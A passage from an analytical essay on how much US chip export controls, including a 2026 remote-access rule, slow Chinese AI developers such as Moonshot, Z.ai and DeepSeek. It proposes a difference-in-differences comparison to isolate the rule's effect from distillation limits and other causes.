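Even a severe chip shortage might change the capability lag by less than evaluators can measure. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, halving a developer's compute puts its compute a little over five months further behind. The effect on capability would probably be smaller, because the developer would distill more and work harder on efficiency. Estimates of the same model's lag differ by six months depending on whether they use DeepSeek's benchmarks or CAISI's. An effect of three or four months would matter to companies and governments, but it could go undetected because the choice of benchmarks can change the estimate by more than that.

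### Other reasons for Chinese models to lag

Chinese developers might also be behind without any controls, because they have much less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, all of which would have bought 1,500 Blackwells at $70,000 each.

Lack of money may be becoming less of a constraint on Chinese developers, because they can fund chips from sources other than AI revenue. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose from $7 billion to about $65 billion by July, so it can raise a great deal by selling new shares. Alibaba and Tencent also have large businesses outside AI that can pay for chips. If developers like Z.ai now have the money and still can't get enough chips, the controls become a better explanation for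 the shortage than they were in 2025.

The controls may also have reduced this revenue, because a company without enough chips cannot serve as many customers. An analyst who compares Chinese and American companies with equal revenue would then leave out part of the controls' effect. An analyst who ignores revenue would instead attribute to the controls differences that would have existed without them.

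Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases is another cause. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, so without that pressure they would probably have bought more of the chips that were legally available. But Beijing might have tolerated dependence on Nvidia for longer if the United States had never restricted chip exports, so part of this effect may also be due to the controls.

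Finally, copying a leader takes time. A Chinese developer has to see what an American model can do, work out how to reproduce it and then train its own model. A lag of a few months is unsurprising for any follower, and it could continue even if Nvidia sold freely in China.

### What would come closer to a test

Measuring the effect of the controls requires a comparison with developers or periods that the controls affected less. The effect of the October 2023 rule is hard to isolate because old stock, H20s and rented chips made the shortage gradual, and training methods changed at the same time.

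The November 2026 rule on remote access is more promising because it affects some developers more than others. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres, according to Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, whom VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) interviewed. Other developers train on a combination of Nvidia and domestic chips. An analyst could compare how much each group's progress changes after the rule, a method known as difference-in-differences:

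effect ≈ change for exposed developers − change for less exposed developers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time between major releases rises from six months to 12 for developers exposed to the rule and from six months to eight for the others. Something else has probably delayed everyone by two months, so the rule's estimated effect is the other four months.

Moonshot's release schedule would provide the first evidence. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would be due around January 2027. The person familiar with its operations told Reuters that K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. A delay before the 17 February licence deadline would be harder to attribute to the rule. If officials approve most licence applications, the rule may have little effect.

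The biggest complication is the American crackdown on distillation, which came at about the same time. Reuters's sources say it has already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. If it affected exposed and less exposed developers equally, it would not distort the comparison, but some developers probably relied on distillation more than others. Reuters reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

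Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the crackdown should mainly affect post-training and intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing should affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the two causes could be separated, because the limits should lead to smaller or later pre-training runs and the crackdown to weaker updates to existing models.

Pre-training compute is therefore a better outcome to measure than release dates or the lag. A developer can release on schedule by training a smaller model, and the lag also depends on what American companies do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow its own progress, a proposal Qian discusses in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If American developers did so, the lag could shrink even as Chinese training slowed. But measuring compute requires developers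 to publish active parameters and token counts.

Finding a suitable comparison group is also difficult. Z.ai works with Huawei, yet one of Reuters's sources expects the rule to delay GLM-5.5, so Z.ai can't count as unaffected. DeepSeek may be less exposed, but it reportedly plans to train its next model on Ascends, and problems with that switch could delay the model for reasons unrelated to the rule. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. If the exposed companies take chips that DeepSeek would otherwise have bought, the rule slows DeepSeek too, and the comparison underestimates the rule's effect.

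Chan proposes tracking the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on domestic chips. He expects the gap to widen in the near term and developers that have already adapted to domestic hardware to gain a head start. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. A strong model trained only on Ascend chips would show that Chinese developers can train one without Nvidia chips, but not how much earlier they could have trained it, or how much larger it would have been, with the chips they couldn't buy.
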